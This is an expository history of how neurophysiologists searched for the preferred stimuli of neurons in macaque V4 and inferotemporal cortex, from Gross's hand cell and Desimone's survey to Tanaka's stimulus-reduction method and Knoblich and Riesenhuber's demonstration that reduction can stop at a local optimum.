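# How physiologists searched for the preferred stimuli of V4 and inferotemporal neurons before deep networks

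## What were physiologists searching for, and how did the search begin?

The preferred stimulus of a visual neuron is the image that makes it fire most strongly on average. From the late 1960s to the 2010s, physiologists tried to find the preferred stimuli of single neurons in area V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT), two regions of the macaque monkey's brain that take part in recognizing objects. They had only minutes to hours with each cell and could not test every possible image, so in practice "preferred stimulus" has always meant the best one that somebody found. In older papers, a cell's "trigger feature" means much the same thing.

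### The pathway and the recordings

Visual signals enter the cerebral cortex at the back of the head, in the primary visual cortex (V1, or striate cortex in older papers). From there, the ventral visual pathway runs forward into the temporal lobe through V2, V4, TEO and TE. TEO is the posterior part of inferotemporal cortex (IT), and TE is the anterior part. Some connections skip a stage, such as those from V2 to TEO, but step-by-step connections are more numerous, according to *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996). Most of the pathway's output to the rest of the brain leaves from TE.

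Monkeys that have lost TE on both sides do very badly at learning tasks that require them to recognize objects by sight. Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972) reviewed the earlier lesion experiments in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*. The animals kept their acuity and their full visual field, and they still learned by touch, hearing, taste and smell. They had lost some "higher" visual function, but nobody could say which, and recording from single cells looked like a way to find out.

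To record from a single neuron, a physiologist lowers a microelectrode, a metal wire insulated except at its tip, into the cortex until the tip is close enough to pick up the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. Gross and his two collaborators recorded from macaques under nitrous oxide, with the muscles paralysed so that the eyes stayed nearly still. The animal faced a screen 57 centimetres away, a distance at which one centimetre covers about one degree of visual angle. The experimenters moved shapes about on the screen and listened to the spikes through a loudspeaker. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes the cell's firing. Gross and his collaborators had used the same equipment to measure receptive fields of under one square degree in V1. In TE the median was 409 square degrees, roughly a 20 by 20 degree patch,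 and every field included or touched the centre of gaze.

Neurons are noisy. The cells in this sample fired between 1 and 30 spikes a second with nothing on the screen, and the same image does not produce the same number of spikes twice, so "response" here means a firing rate averaged over repeated presentations. This average also depends on how recently the stimulus was shown and on the state of the brain. Most of the cells responded less and less to a stimulus repeated at intervals of under five seconds, and some TE cells needed more than fifteen seconds of rest. When the scalp recording showed large, slow waves, a cell that had been firing vigorously might respond weakly or not at all until the experimenters roused the animal with a sound, a touch or a smell. To get a usable curve, Gross and colleagues usually averaged ten sweeps of a stimulus across the screen. Twelve years later, in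 *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) showed each stimulus at least five times in each of two directions of motion, randomly interleaved with the others. They compared only stimuli from the same block of trials, because the responsiveness of many IT cells drifts.

### The search as a maximization

The physiologist wants to find the image *x*\* that maximizes *f*(*x*), the neuron's expected response to image *x*. Each presentation of *x* gives *f*(*x*) plus some noise. Averaging *n* presentations shrinks the error only by the square root of *n*, so halving the error takes four times as many presentations. If single responses have a standard deviation of 4 spikes a second, averaging ten presentations leaves a standard error of about 1.3, and two images whose true responses differ by 1 spike a second can easily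 be ranked in the wrong order. In a long list, the top image ranks first partly because its true response is high and partly because noise happened to raise its average.

Repetition also limits how many images an experimenter can test in a session. At five seconds per presentation and ten presentations per image, each image takes 50 seconds, so an experimenter can test 72 images an hour.

Physiologists most lack a gradient, which describes how a neuron's response would change if each point of the image became slightly lighter or darker. Anyone can compute the gradient for an artificial neural network, because all the connections and their strengths are known. In a brain, neither is available. For this reason, Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, describe the neuron as a black box, meaning that an experimenter can only show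 an image, measure the response, and choose the next image.

Even a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, allows 2^100 different pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Showing each one once, at one picture a second, would take around three trillion times the age of the universe. These pictures also have no greys, colour, smooth curves, depth or motion. According to Xiao and Kreiman, typical experiments show between 100 and 10,000 images. Ten thousand grids would be about one in 10^26 of the possible ones.

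Nobody needs to try every grid, because two grids that differ in one square will mostly evoke similar responses, and the great majority look like television static, which few people would expect any neuron to prefer. But these are already assumptions about the neuron. Every practical search relies on some assumption of this kind, since without one there is no reason to show any picture before any other. It therefore matters how good the assumption is and what happens to the result when it is wrong.

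Physiologists who test a sample of photographs also risk missing the stimulus a neuron prefers. Xiao and Kreiman examined this risk using units (artificial neurons) of image-recognition networks as stand-ins for cells, since a network can be tested on 1.4 million photographs. When they drew samples of the size physiologists use, the best photograph in the sample fell well short of the best in the full collection. They concluded that typical experiments probably miss the stimuli a neuron prefers. Even the full collection did not contain the maximum. For one unit, the best photograph gave an activation of about 41, while a synthetic image reached 72. A network unit is only a rough model of a neuron, so these figures don't carry over to the monkey, but the same difficulty does, and noise in real cells adds to it.

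### Why bars and edges stopped working

In V1, physiologists had a very good guess about which stimuli to try. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown, first in cats and then in monkeys, that cells there respond to bars and edges at a particular orientation. This reduces the search to a few quantities: the bar's position, orientation, width, length and direction of motion. A V1 cell also fires some spikes when the bar is at slightly the wrong angle, so the experimenter can turn the bar, hear the firing rise or fall, settle on the best angle, and then adjust the width, without testing every combination.

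Hubel and Wiesel also saw that, from one type of cell to the next, the effective stimulus became more specific while the cell tolerated more variation in where the stimulus fell on the retina. They ended their 1965 paper on the cat with the remark that "how far such analysis can be carried is anyone's guess" (quoted in Gross, 2002, *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*). IT was an obvious place to look for cells that continued this progression.

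Charles Gross, who made the first attempt, had trained as a psychologist and had never switched on an oscilloscope before he set out to record from IT at MIT. In a memoir for the Society for Neuroscience, he calls the experiment "naïve and simplistic". The standard stimulus was diffuse light, which researchers already knew worked poorly on cortical cells. The group detected a response in about a quarter of the cells by averaging over 100 or more presentations. They tested about 30 cells with moving and stationary circles, edges and bars, and none responded. In their 1967 paper, they suggested that IT might be organized fundamentally differently from V1, that the stimuli might have been unsuitable, or that the anaesthetic might have been to blame. Gross adds in his memoir that nobody had corrected the focus of the monkeys' eyes.

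If a cell responds to none of the stimuli shown, it may have no visual function, its preferred stimulus may not have been tried, or the animal may have been badly prepared. The experimenter also has no clue what to try next, because there are no weaker responses to build on.

The group then turned to awake monkeys and to stimuli that would hold their interest. They presented an eye, a wiggling finger, a bottle brush or a burning cotton swab through small windows in a board. Most cells now fired vigorously to almost anything the monkey looked at attentively, so the group named them "attention units". These responses revealed little about how the cells responded to images, because the firing might have depended on the monkey's interest, on the object being at the centre of its gaze, or on both. To separate the two, Gross went back to anaesthetized animals, working at Harvard with Carlos Eduardo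 Rocha-Miranda and David Bender, with the animals' eyes properly corrected.

Gross and colleagues reported on 263 neurons, 205 of them in TE and the rest in or near the cortex just behind it. This time, visual stimulation changed the firing of 82% of the TE cells. They noted that this figure is probably a little high, because it takes longer to classify a cell as unresponsive than to show that it responds, and they lost some cells before they could decide. For a fifth of the responsive TE cells, they found only stimuli that lowered the firing rate. These cells are hard to include in a search for the largest response, because either no image would make them fire more than a blank screen does, or the search had not yet found one that would.

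Bars drove many IT cells but did not explain their selectivity. A slit of light one degree wide was usually more effective than a circle, a wide rectangle or a diffuse flash. Yet many cells that responded to a slit responded much the same whatever its length, width or orientation, which is odd for an area that is supposed to continue a trend towards greater specificity. Other cells did not respond to slits but did respond to other stimuli. Of 128 cells that responded to dark shapes, about 50 responded best to some rectangle. For the rest, the best stimulus tested was a particular, more complicated shape. Tanaka's laboratory later compared a fixed set of 32 simple stimuli, 16 bars and 16 coloured squares, with a complex feature chosen for each cell. Tanaka reports that most TE cells did not respond to any of the simple stimuli, or responded negligibly compared with their response to the complex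 feature.

### The hand cell

The best-known cell in the 1972 paper did not respond to any light stimulus the experimenters tried. After running out of ideas, they waved a hand in front of the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours cutting shapes out of paper and moving them across the screen, trying to find out what about the hand had made the cell fire.

They then ranked the shapes by the strength of the response. The ranking matched how much each shape resembled the shadow of a monkey's hand, but it did not match any simple physical dimension. Gross and colleagues specified that this was similarity "(for us)". Fingers pointing up or sideways worked well, while fingers pointing down evoked very little response. The paper notes that a monkey usually sees its own hand with the fingers up or to the side.

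The parenthesis matters because it shows that people judged the similarity by eye, and they could not say which features they were relying on. With a physical measure, such as the number of corners or the ratio of edge to area, the experimenters would have known which shape to cut next, and anyone could have checked the prediction on another cell. Twelve hours of work had produced only a ranking of the cutouts and the observation that the better ones looked like a hand, which allowed neither. The cell might have been responding to hands, to several parallel prongs on a blob, or to something else that hands and the better cutouts share and that no one in the room could put into words.

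Chance played a part elsewhere in the study too. The group had not planned to test colour, but they tried some coloured slides on a cell that had ignored all the standard stimuli. It responded strongly, and they worked out that it required red or orange. After that they often used coloured light. Several cells fired much more to a solid object held at the screen than to any flat picture of it, even with one eye covered. At least three TE cells responded more strongly to complex coloured patterns, including photographs of faces or trees, than to the standard stimuli, but the experimenters never determined which features caused the responses. Each of these discoveries gave the group more kinds of stimuli to try, and each came from a cell on which the existing stimuli had failed. When a cell responded passably to a slit, the group had less reason to try odd shapes and so tested it less with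 them.

Many other cells seemed unselective. The paper allows that they might really be indifferent to shape, or that they might have had "complex and specific trigger features that we never found". The second possibility was plausible because some cells in the same sample had turned out to be very specific once the right object appeared, and the data could not exclude it.

### Faces, and a slow reception

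The wave of the hand was an accident, but Gross lists several influences that had helped prepare the group to notice its effect. He had visited the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 had predicted "gnostic" neurons, single cells for faces, hands, facial expressions and the like, and had proposed that some of them were in the region where Gross was recording. Hans-Lukas Teuber, the head of the MIT department, used to tell stories about patients who could no longer recognize faces after damage to the temporal lobe. Jerry Lettvin, who worked down the hall, studied "bug detectors" in the frog and coined the term "grandmother cell" for an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Even so, the group left the hand cell out of the draft of its first report, for *Science* in 1969. Teuber read the draft and urged them to include it.

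According to Gross, nobody tried to repeat, extend or refute the findings for the next twelve years. He suspects that the scarcity of numbers, the hand-moved stimuli and the objects themselves put readers off. One of the most effective objects was a toilet brush. When a journal editor demanded that the group remove the figure showing it, they deleted a different figure and renumbered the rest.

Edmund Rolls, a British neurophysiologist, gives a different account in *Face Neurons* (2011). His begins in 1976, with a study of reward in awake monkeys that tested whether IT cells signal that something is good to eat. They do not, but his group found cells that responded only to complicated stimuli. Rolls, Judge and Sanghera (1977) described earlier recordings from anaesthetized monkeys similarly, saying that bars or edges might be effective but that a cell sometimes seemed to need something much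 more complex. They did not yet write about face-selective cells because, according to Rolls, they wanted more evidence first, in a field where Hubel and Wiesel's work on bars and edges dominated.

In 1979, David Perrett, Rolls and a colleague published a short report on 50 cells near the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, the long groove along the upper edge of IT. All 50 responded to faces and hardly at all to gratings or simple geometrical shapes. But 32 also responded to other arousing or unpleasant sights, leaving 18 that were selective for faces. Some of these responded only when a particular feature (the eyes, mouth or hair) was visible.

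The 1972 group found face cells first if it is enough that a photograph of a face was the best stimulus anyone had tried. But they mentioned trees in the same sentence and said outright that the crucial features were unknown. A claim of selectivity requires both ruling out general arousal and covering up parts of the face, and the 1979 report was the earlier of the two to do so.

Neither group had found grandmother cells. A face cell fires at different rates to different faces, and Rolls emphasizes that this pattern of responses differs from cell to cell. Gross agrees that even the most selective face cells usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of other faces. Physiologists who know which face makes a cell fire most therefore still don't know how sharply its response drops for other faces.

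### The first systematic survey

By the early 1980s the literature contained some striking anecdotes, but no one knew how common such cells were. Desimone and colleagues, including Gross, set out to test a large sample of TE cells using the same procedure throughout.

They began with a hand-held projector and simple slits, edges and bars, from 1 to 20 degrees in length and width, in at least four orientations and four colours as well as white and black. They then used 14 solid objects: models of a human head, a hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a coiled snake and a spider, a furry monkey doll, and six brushes in different colours. They chose some objects because monkeys want them, some because monkeys stare at or fear them, and some, including the brushes, because they had been effective stimuli before.

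If a cell responded more to some objects than to others, the experimenters tried to find out why by removing some of the objects' features. They showed plain cutouts, which kept an object's outline without its colour or inner detail, and photographs in four to ten rearranged pieces, which kept most of the colour and detail but destroyed the arrangement. They also showed isolated parts, photographs at half and twice the size, similar objects, gratings and textures. A motorized arm could move the objects past the animal under computer control, so for this stage the results no longer depended on how someone moved a stimulus by hand.

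They recorded from 151 cells in three monkeys. Of these, 20 responded to nothing and 21 responded too weakly or erratically to study, which left 110.

| Outcome in Desimone and colleagues' survey | Cells |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 151 |
| No response, or too weak to study | 41 |
| Studied | 110 |
| Similar response to everything | 44 |
| Selective | 66 |
| – for shape, colour, texture or a mixture of these | 33 |
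| – for hands | 2 |
| – for faces | 3 |
| – for something the experimenters could not identify | 28 |

Only 5 of the 151 cells were selective for particular objects, which counted against reading the hand cell as a sign that IT consists of object detectors. Most selective cells were selective only in degree, and well over half of them gave at least a weak response to every stimulus in the set. A picture of any complexity would probably activate most of IT.

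Nearly three quarters of the selective cells in the survey responded better to at least one of the objects than to any slit or bar. Of the 24 cells selective for shape, 14 did not respond to bars at all, so a study that used only bars would have classified them as unresponsive. One of these cells responded to the hand and the brush but not to the apple. For this cell, the procedure worked as intended and led from a list of household objects to a feature. Tests with cutouts showed that the cell responded to any shape with an irregular edge but not to straight-edged rectangles.

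Desimone and colleagues examined their two hand cells much more closely than the cell of 1972 had been examined. The one they describe in detail responded to a model hand from the front and the back, to photographs of human and monkey hands, and almost as strongly to a plain white cutout. Filling in the gaps between the fingers abolished the response. So did replacing the hand with a comb-like shape with similarly spaced prongs, which counts against the simplest alternative, that the cell was responding to parallel stripes. Unlike the earlier cell, it responded to the hand in any orientation. Desimone and colleagues conceded that someone might find a simpler feature that explained the responses. They argued for keeping the word "hand" because a full list of the requirements (four long curved spokes and a short one from one end of a core, flesh-coloured and finely textured) was turning into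 a description of a hand.

The three face cells lay far apart, so the group ran a second experiment in the superior temporal sulcus, where others had reported more of them. Of 50 cells there, 17 responded strongly to the model head and weakly or not at all to anything else. In one illustrated cell, removing the eyes, the snout or the colour from a picture of a monkey's face cut the response by about 40%, and scrambling the features nearly abolished it. No single part evoked as strong a response as the whole face. The other 33 cells did not respond well to anything in the set. The set happened to include a face, and what these other cells might have responded to is unknown.

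### Twenty-eight cells without an explanation

After what they called extensive testing, the experimenters wrote that the dimensions of the selectivity "eluded us" for 28 of the survey's 66 selective cells (42%). These cells responded clearly to some of the objects and hardly to bars or edges, and did so reliably enough that the experimenters were confident they were selective. One such cell might respond to a brush and a hand, which share no obvious feature or meaning that the ineffective objects lack. None of the available simple shapes, colours or textures evoked a response.

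The reason is probably that the tests were too coarse. A cutout removes all of the colour and inner detail, and scrambling breaks up the whole arrangement. If a cell needs, say, a dark disc above a lighter bar somewhere inside the object, that combination is missing from the cutout, from the scrambled photograph, and from any test with one shape, one colour or one texture alone. Every test comes back negative, and together the results do not show what the cell responds to. The experimenters also could not easily make a picture halfway between two others while they were still recording from the cell. With scissors, a camera and a shelf of objects, they could mostly test only the features they could name.

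A better method than cutting paper shapes had to offer at least one of three improvements. It could change an effective image in much smaller steps, so that the response might fall gradually and show which part mattered. It could replace the assorted objects with shapes that varied along measured dimensions, so that a ranking like the one for the hand cell could be compared with those measurements. Or it could use the responses so far to choose the next image, instead of leaving the choice to the experimenter. Physiologists tried all of these approaches over the next three decades. The first to succeed on a large scale grew directly out of the 1984 paper cutouts. Tanaka and his colleagues still simplified an effective object, but they used a computer to alter the picture.

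## How does stimulus reduction find a critical feature, and can it stop at the wrong one?

Keiji Tanaka, a physiologist at the RIKEN institute in Saitama, Japan, turned simplification into a routine that his laboratory applied to hundreds of cells. The experimenter starts with an object that makes the cell fire and removes whatever isn't needed for the response. The simplest image that still evokes the maximal response is called the cell's critical feature.

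### From a water bottle to an ellipse

The experimenters anaesthetized the monkeys. Once the electrode had picked up a single cell's spikes, they held up many three-dimensional models of animals and plants and turned them to show different sides at different angles. They filmed the effective ones with a video camera and used a computer to show the pictures on a television monitor and find the most effective one. Then they simplified this picture step by step, for example by removing its colour or texture or by replacing a complicated outline with a plain geometrical one, and checked the cell's response each time.

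Tanaka illustrates the process with a cell that responded to a water bottle. The experimenters reduced the bottle to a vertical ellipse with a single downward projection. They showed each picture ten times, and the published responses are fractions of the response to the bottle.

The search starts with the most effective object picture, *x*₀. The average measured response to a picture *x* is written *f̂*(*x*). At each step, the experimenter simplifies the current picture, *x*ₖ, to make a new one, *x*′. If *f̂*(*x*′) is about as high as *f̂*(*x*ₖ), or higher, *x*′ becomes the current picture. If it is clearly lower, the experimenter puts back what was removed and removes something else. The search stops when every simplification the experimenter tries lowers the response.

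Removing one detail at a time is much faster than testing every combination. Suppose a picture has ten details that an experimenter could remove. Keeping or removing each one gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, but removing them one at a time takes at most 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 tests. At ten presentations per picture and five seconds per presentation, 55 tests take about 46 minutes and 1,024 take more than 14 hours. In a later experiment on monkeys that had spent a year learning to tell 28 shapes apart, Tanaka's group skipped the reduction "for the sake of time".

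The drawback of this saving is that the order of the steps can affect the result. Imagine a cell that fires fully if a picture contains either a dark disc or a sharp corner, and a starting picture that contains both. An experimenter who removes the disc first sees no change, leaves it out, and then identifies the corner as the critical feature because the response falls without it. Removing the corner first would have led to the disc instead. In either case, the experimenter has applied the rule correctly but found only one of the two features that can drive the cell.

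Noise causes a different kind of error, in which small losses go unnoticed and add up. If single responses have a standard deviation of 4 spikes a second, the difference between two averages of ten presentations has a standard error of about 1.8. For a cell that fires 20 spikes a second, a simplification that reduces the response by 5% lowers it by only 1 spike a second, too little to detect reliably. Ten such losses in a row would leave 60% of the original response. Experimenters can detect this decline by comparing every picture with the original, as in the figures for the water bottle, rather than only with the picture before it.

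### Testing the answer on a pear

After the reduction, the experimenters altered the critical feature to see which of its properties mattered. Tanaka's example is a TE cell that responded more strongly to a model of a pear than to any other object in the usual set. Its critical feature was a rounded body joined by a smooth, concave neck to a rounded head that stuck out towards ten o'clock.

| Change to the pear shape | Effect on the response |
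|---|---|
| Head alone or body alone | No response |
| Square head instead of a round one | Response disappeared |
| Body cut in half | Down 51% |
| Neck with sharp corners | Down 78% |
| Straight neck | Down 85% |
| Upper right or lower left half of the contour alone | No response |
| Projection of a different width or length | Little effect |

These tests are much more informative than the ranking of paper shapes for the 1972 hand cell. Anyone could redraw the shapes and try them on another cell, and the results in the table support each part of the description. The head must be round because a square one fails, and the neck must be curved because a straight one removes most of the response. This cell is an unusually good case, and Tanaka presents it as one of those whose selectivity the group determined most clearly.

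The tests can also show that a longer neck or a larger head would have been better, if the experimenter tries the right variants. Reduction can't show this because it only takes things away. But all the variants in the table closely resemble the pear, so they can't show how the cell would have responded to something quite different.

### Moderately complex features

The laboratory's first large report, *Coding visual images of objects in the inferotemporal cortex of the macaque monkey* (Tanaka, Saito and colleagues, 1991), presented the main conclusion. Bars or discs, adjusted only in size, orientation or colour, were enough for most cells in the rearmost third or quarter of IT. In the rest of IT, most cells required something more complex for their maximal response: a complicated shape for some, and a combination of a shape with a texture or a colour for others.

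Tanaka calls these features "moderately complex". They are more complex than the orientations, sizes, colours and simple textures that drive V1 cells, but a single one isn't enough to identify an object. Tanaka and colleagues described them as partial features shared by the images of several different natural objects. A rounded head on a rounded body, for example, could fit a pear, a gourd or some birds. The group proposed that the brain represents an object by the combination of active cells, each signalling one partial feature.

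This offered an alternative to the grandmother cell. It could also explain the 28 cells whose responses had puzzled Desimone and colleagues, since each might need a partial feature that its effective objects happen to share.

The critical features were quite specific in some respects but not others. Tanaka reports that swapping light and dark more than halved the response in 60% of the cells tested, and that replacing the feature with a line drawing of its contour did so in 70%. Turning the feature by 90 degrees also more than halved the response of most cells. Tolerance for changes in size varied, with 21% of cells responding over a range of more than four octaves (a sixteenfold change in size) and 43% over less than two. Position mattered least, since a cell mostly kept its preference for one shape over another throughout its large receptive field.

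Faces were the main exception. All five cells the group recorded on one electrode track were selective for faces. For one cell, the experimenters could reduce the face to a combination of the eyes and nose, but for the other four they found nothing simpler that worked. So the procedure does not always end in a simple shape. When a cell's response depends on most of an object, every removal lowers the response and the search stops early. The search would also stop early if the experimenters failed to think of the right simplification, and the two cases look the same in the data.

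### Where along the pathway does this selectivity appear?

Kobatake and Tanaka (1994), in *Neuronal selectivities to complex object features in the ventral visual pathway*, used the same reduction method to compare cells in V2, V4, and posterior and anterior IT. They found each cell's critical feature, then tested the cell with the fixed set of 32 bars and coloured squares.

They compared the cells by the ratio of the best response to any simple stimulus to the best response to any stimulus. A ratio of 1 means that some bar or square evokes as strong a response as any picture tried. A ratio near 0 means that the cell needs its complex feature to respond strongly. In his review, Tanaka divides the cells at 0.25 and 0.75 and acknowledges that these borders are arbitrary.

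In TE, most cells had very low ratios. In V4 and TEO, some cells needed a complex feature as strictly as TE cells did, some responded moderately to a bar or a square and more strongly to a complex feature, and others responded maximally to a simple stimulus. These kinds of cells lay side by side on the same electrode tracks. The group found no clear evidence that V2 cells were selective for complex features.

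Kobatake and Tanaka took the mixture as a sign that local networks in V4 and posterior IT build the selectivity. If a network combines simple features into complex ones, a physiologist recording from its cells at random should find some near the input that respond to bars, some near the output that need the complex feature, and some in between. That reading is reasonable, but the recordings do not show which cells are connected, and a mixture of cell types could also exist without one type providing input to another.

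Errors in either of the two searches also distort the ratio. If reduction misses the best stimulus, the denominator is too small and the cell looks simpler than it is. For example, if a cell has a ratio of 0.4 but some untested picture would have made it fire twice as strongly as the best stimulus found, the true ratio is 0.2, and the cell belongs in the group that needs complex features. The bars can cause the opposite error. They came in only four orientations and two sizes, so a cell that prefers an orientation halfway between two of them gets a ratio that is too low. Tanaka notes that the set evoked good but not maximal responses even in V2 and V4 cells selective only for orientation, colour and size. Neither error seems large enough to erase the difference between V2 and TE, but both make the exact proportions of cells in each group uncertain.

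### Columns

By 1992, physiologists knew that the early visual cortex is organized in columns. Cells along a path straight down through the cortical sheet share a preference, and the preference changes as the electrode moves sideways. Each known type of column concerned a single quantity, such as the orientation of a line, the direction of motion, or which eye dominates. In *Columns for visual features of objects in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Fujita, Tanaka and colleagues (1992) asked whether the cortex could arrange visual shape in the same way. This was uncertain because shape varies in very many ways at once and the cortical sheet has only two dimensions.

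They first recorded from two neighbouring cells with the same electrode. They determined the critical feature of one cell and recorded how the other responded. In most cases the second cell also responded to the first cell's best and second-best stimuli, though it might prefer a slightly different version.

To measure how far the similarity extended, they worked out the critical feature of a cell in the middle of a long electrode track. They then tested all the other cells on the track with a fixed set of pictures: the feature, rotated versions of it, and control pictures that the first cell had not responded to. When the track ran perpendicular to the surface, cells through nearly the whole thickness of the cortex responded to the feature or a rotated version of it. When the track ran obliquely, these responses stopped after a horizontal distance of about 400 micrometres on average. Cells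 further away responded either to nothing in the set or to some of the controls.

Tanaka estimated that the dorsal part of TE contains 1,300 columns by dividing its surface into squares of 500 by 500 micrometres. The squares are slightly wider than 400 micrometres because the measured width of a column is too small when the electrode clips its edge. Nobody had counted 1,300 different features, so the number doesn't measure the size of the monkey's visual alphabet.

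Later measurements suggest that the number of features may be smaller. Tanaka's group exposed part of TE and filmed it under red light. Active tissue takes oxygen from the blood, and blood with less oxygen absorbs more of this light, so active regions look darker. They first used electrodes to determine the critical features of 15 to 25 cells, then showed the monkey these features while filming. Each feature produced one to seven dark spots in a region of 3.3 by 6.1 millimetres. One of the spots covered the site where the electrode had found the cell, and the spots averaged 490 micrometres across, close to the width that the electrode tracks had suggested for a column. If a single feature can activate seven spots in that small region, there must be fewer distinct features than columns.

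The borders between columns were blurred too. Three cells from one electrode track had different but related critical features, all involving a change in brightness. The spots of cortex these features activated overlapped at the track but extended from it in different directions, together covering 1,100 micrometres. When the group showed a face in five views from left to right profile, the active spot moved steadily across the cortex. Tanaka therefore replaced the picture of separate columns with one in which several columns for related features overlap.

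### Simpler pictures, new patches of activity

If each column responds to one of the features that make up an object, removing part of a picture should switch off some columns and leave the rest unchanged, without switching on any new ones. In 2001 Kazushige Tsunoda, Manabu Tanifuji and others filmed the cortex while they showed monkeys whole objects and simplified versions of them. *Stimulus Simplification and Object Representation* (Knoblich and Riesenhuber, 2002) sorts the results into 12 pairs of an original and a simplified picture. Simplification only removed active patches in 5 pairs, only added them in 2, and did both in the other 5. New patches therefore appeared in 7 of the 12 pairs.

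One of the objects, a fire extinguisher, activated three patches. Its body alone activated two of these and one new patch. Tsunoda and colleagues then recorded from single cells in the patches. Cells in the new patch responded to a rectangular shape, but a curved line like the one in the whole extinguisher inhibited them. They concluded that the cortex represents an object by both the columns that are active and those that are silent, since one feature can silence a column that responds to another.

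This explains why the response often went up as Tanaka's group simplified the picture during reductions. Removing a detail that inhibits the cell raises its response. Tanaka later wrote that a description of a column's selectivity should include both the simplest feature that maximally activates it and the features that suppress it. Two cells can have the same critical feature but be suppressed by different features, and reduction doesn't record this difference because the experimenter discards the suppressing details along the way.

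Suppression also affects which object the search starts from, because the experimenter chooses that object by its total effect on the cell. If an object contains the cell's ideal feature next to something that inhibits the cell, the response will be poor and the experimenter will put the object aside. The experimenter then reduces a different object, even though reducing the first would have uncovered the feature.

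*Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* (2025) reported that some neurons responded to the head of a computer-drawn monkey alone, or to its headless body alone, but not to the whole monkey. This surprised the experimenters, because the whole monkey had the same head and body in the same places. A physiologist who surveyed these neurons with models of whole animals would see no response to a monkey and would have no reason to start removing parts from it.

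### A face unit that seemed to prefer a handle

Ulf Knoblich and Maximilian Riesenhuber of MIT had a more basic objection. They obtained the pictures Tsunoda and colleagues had used and ran them through a computer model of the ventral pathway, in which they knew exactly what every unit preferred.

The model, HMAX, alternates between two types of layer. Units in the first type compare their part of the image with a template, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each unit in the second type takes the largest response among several template units that detect the same feature at different positions and sizes, so it tolerates changes in both. After two rounds of this, 256 units respond to fairly complex features, roughly as cells in V4 or posterior IT do. Knoblich and Riesenhuber connected these to 200 further units and set the connection strengths so that each of the 200 responded most strongly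 to one particular face. The maximum response was 1.0.

They showed all these face units the 12 pairs and called a unit active if its response exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, simplification removed active units in 5 pairs, added them in 2, and did both in 5, the same counts as in the monkeys. Since units tuned to whole faces can produce this pattern, the appearance of new patches does not prove that the cells in them are tuned to simple parts of objects.

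The exact match is less impressive than it looks. Sorting 12 pairs into three groups leaves a fair amount of room for coincidence, the threshold was free to vary, and a patch of cortex containing many cells is not equivalent to a single model unit. The 256 feature units matched less well. Simplifying a picture activated additional units too often, mainly because some of the simplified pictures of the fire extinguisher had more contrast than the original photograph, and these units are very sensitive to contrast. A plain black silhouette may likewise drive a cell better than a photograph because it is darker against its background, whatever its shape.

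Tsunoda and colleagues recorded from a cell that responded to the fire extinguisher and, after simplifying the picture, wrote that the cell "seemed to require sharp protrusions for activation". Knoblich and Riesenhuber showed the same series of pictures to one of their face units. It responded weakly to the whole extinguisher, more strongly as the picture became simpler, and most strongly to the handle. By the rules of reduction, this unit would also be said to prefer sharp protrusions, even though its preferred stimulus is a face, which has no obvious sharp protrusions and drives it about twice as strongly as the handle does.

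The reduction had reached a local optimum, a stimulus that no small allowed change improves even though a better one exists. The neuron responded more strongly to the handle than to the other versions of the extinguisher, so the search stopped there. To get from the handle to a face, an experimenter would have to add an oval outline, two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right places, and the procedure gives no reason to do so.

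Reduction is especially prone to this problem because each step can only make the picture simpler. A face is more complicated than a handle, so no series of simplifications leads from the handle to the face, however gradual the steps. More repetitions would reduce the noise and make the experimenter more confident in the result, but the search would still stop at the handle.

Knoblich and Riesenhuber also question what "simpler" means. A pattern that looks simple to a person may activate more of a visual system's filters than one that looks complicated. The experimenter judges simplicity by eye, much as Gross and colleagues judged how closely their cutouts resembled a hand. If the cell's inputs divide up the image differently, removing what looks to a person like one detail may change several of those inputs at once.

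However, the test put reduction at a disadvantage compared with the actual procedure. It started from the fire extinguisher, to which the unit responded only weakly, whereas Tanaka's routine starts with the most effective of a large number of objects. If those had included a face, the unit would have responded most to it, and reduction would have started there. Tanaka's group found four cells for which they could not simplify a face at all, which shows that reduction can identify a face cell if it starts from a face. The model unit's result shows that the real cell could have been a face cell, given its responses to these pictures, but does not establish that it was one.

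The physiologist has no way to tell a weak starting response from a strong one. Knoblich and Riesenhuber knew that 0.5 was half of the maximum because they had built the unit. With a real cell, the physiologist can only compare a response with the best one so far. A cell that fires 20 spikes a second to a handle may be near its limit, or it may be capable of 40, and a reduction that ends at 20 looks equally successful in both cases.

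### Tanaka's reply and the evidence from neighbours

Tanaka has acknowledged much of this. The first survey of objects cannot cover everything in the world, so it may miss some very effective features. Recording time and imagination limit how many simplifications an experimenter can test. Tanaka noted that other physiologists had questioned the method's objectivity for these reasons.

The experiment on trained monkeys from Tanaka's own laboratory gives an idea of how often the first survey misses a better stimulus. The group compared each cell's response to the best animal or plant model with its responses to 28 shapes that the monkeys had learned. About 25% of the cells responded most to one of the shapes. Even in untrained monkeys, which had no experience of the shapes, 5% of TE cells did. For those cells, a reduction that began with the best object would have started from the wrong stimulus,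 or at least a worse one. The real rate of such misses must be higher, since 28 shapes are a tiny sample of what the group could have tried.

Tanaka defended reduction by arguing that the alternatives also have limits. Some physiologists had used mathematically complete sets of shapes, which can be added together to make any contour. Such a set is fully general only if a cell's response to a sum of shapes equals the sum of its responses to the individual shapes, and nobody expects that so far along the visual pathway. Others had combined arcs of different curvature into a large number of shapes. Tanaka accepted that this worked in V4 but doubted that the shapes were complicated enough for TE. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes replacing reduction with one of these methods, but it doesn't make a particular critical feature more likely to be right, because reduction and its alternatives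 can all be unreliable.

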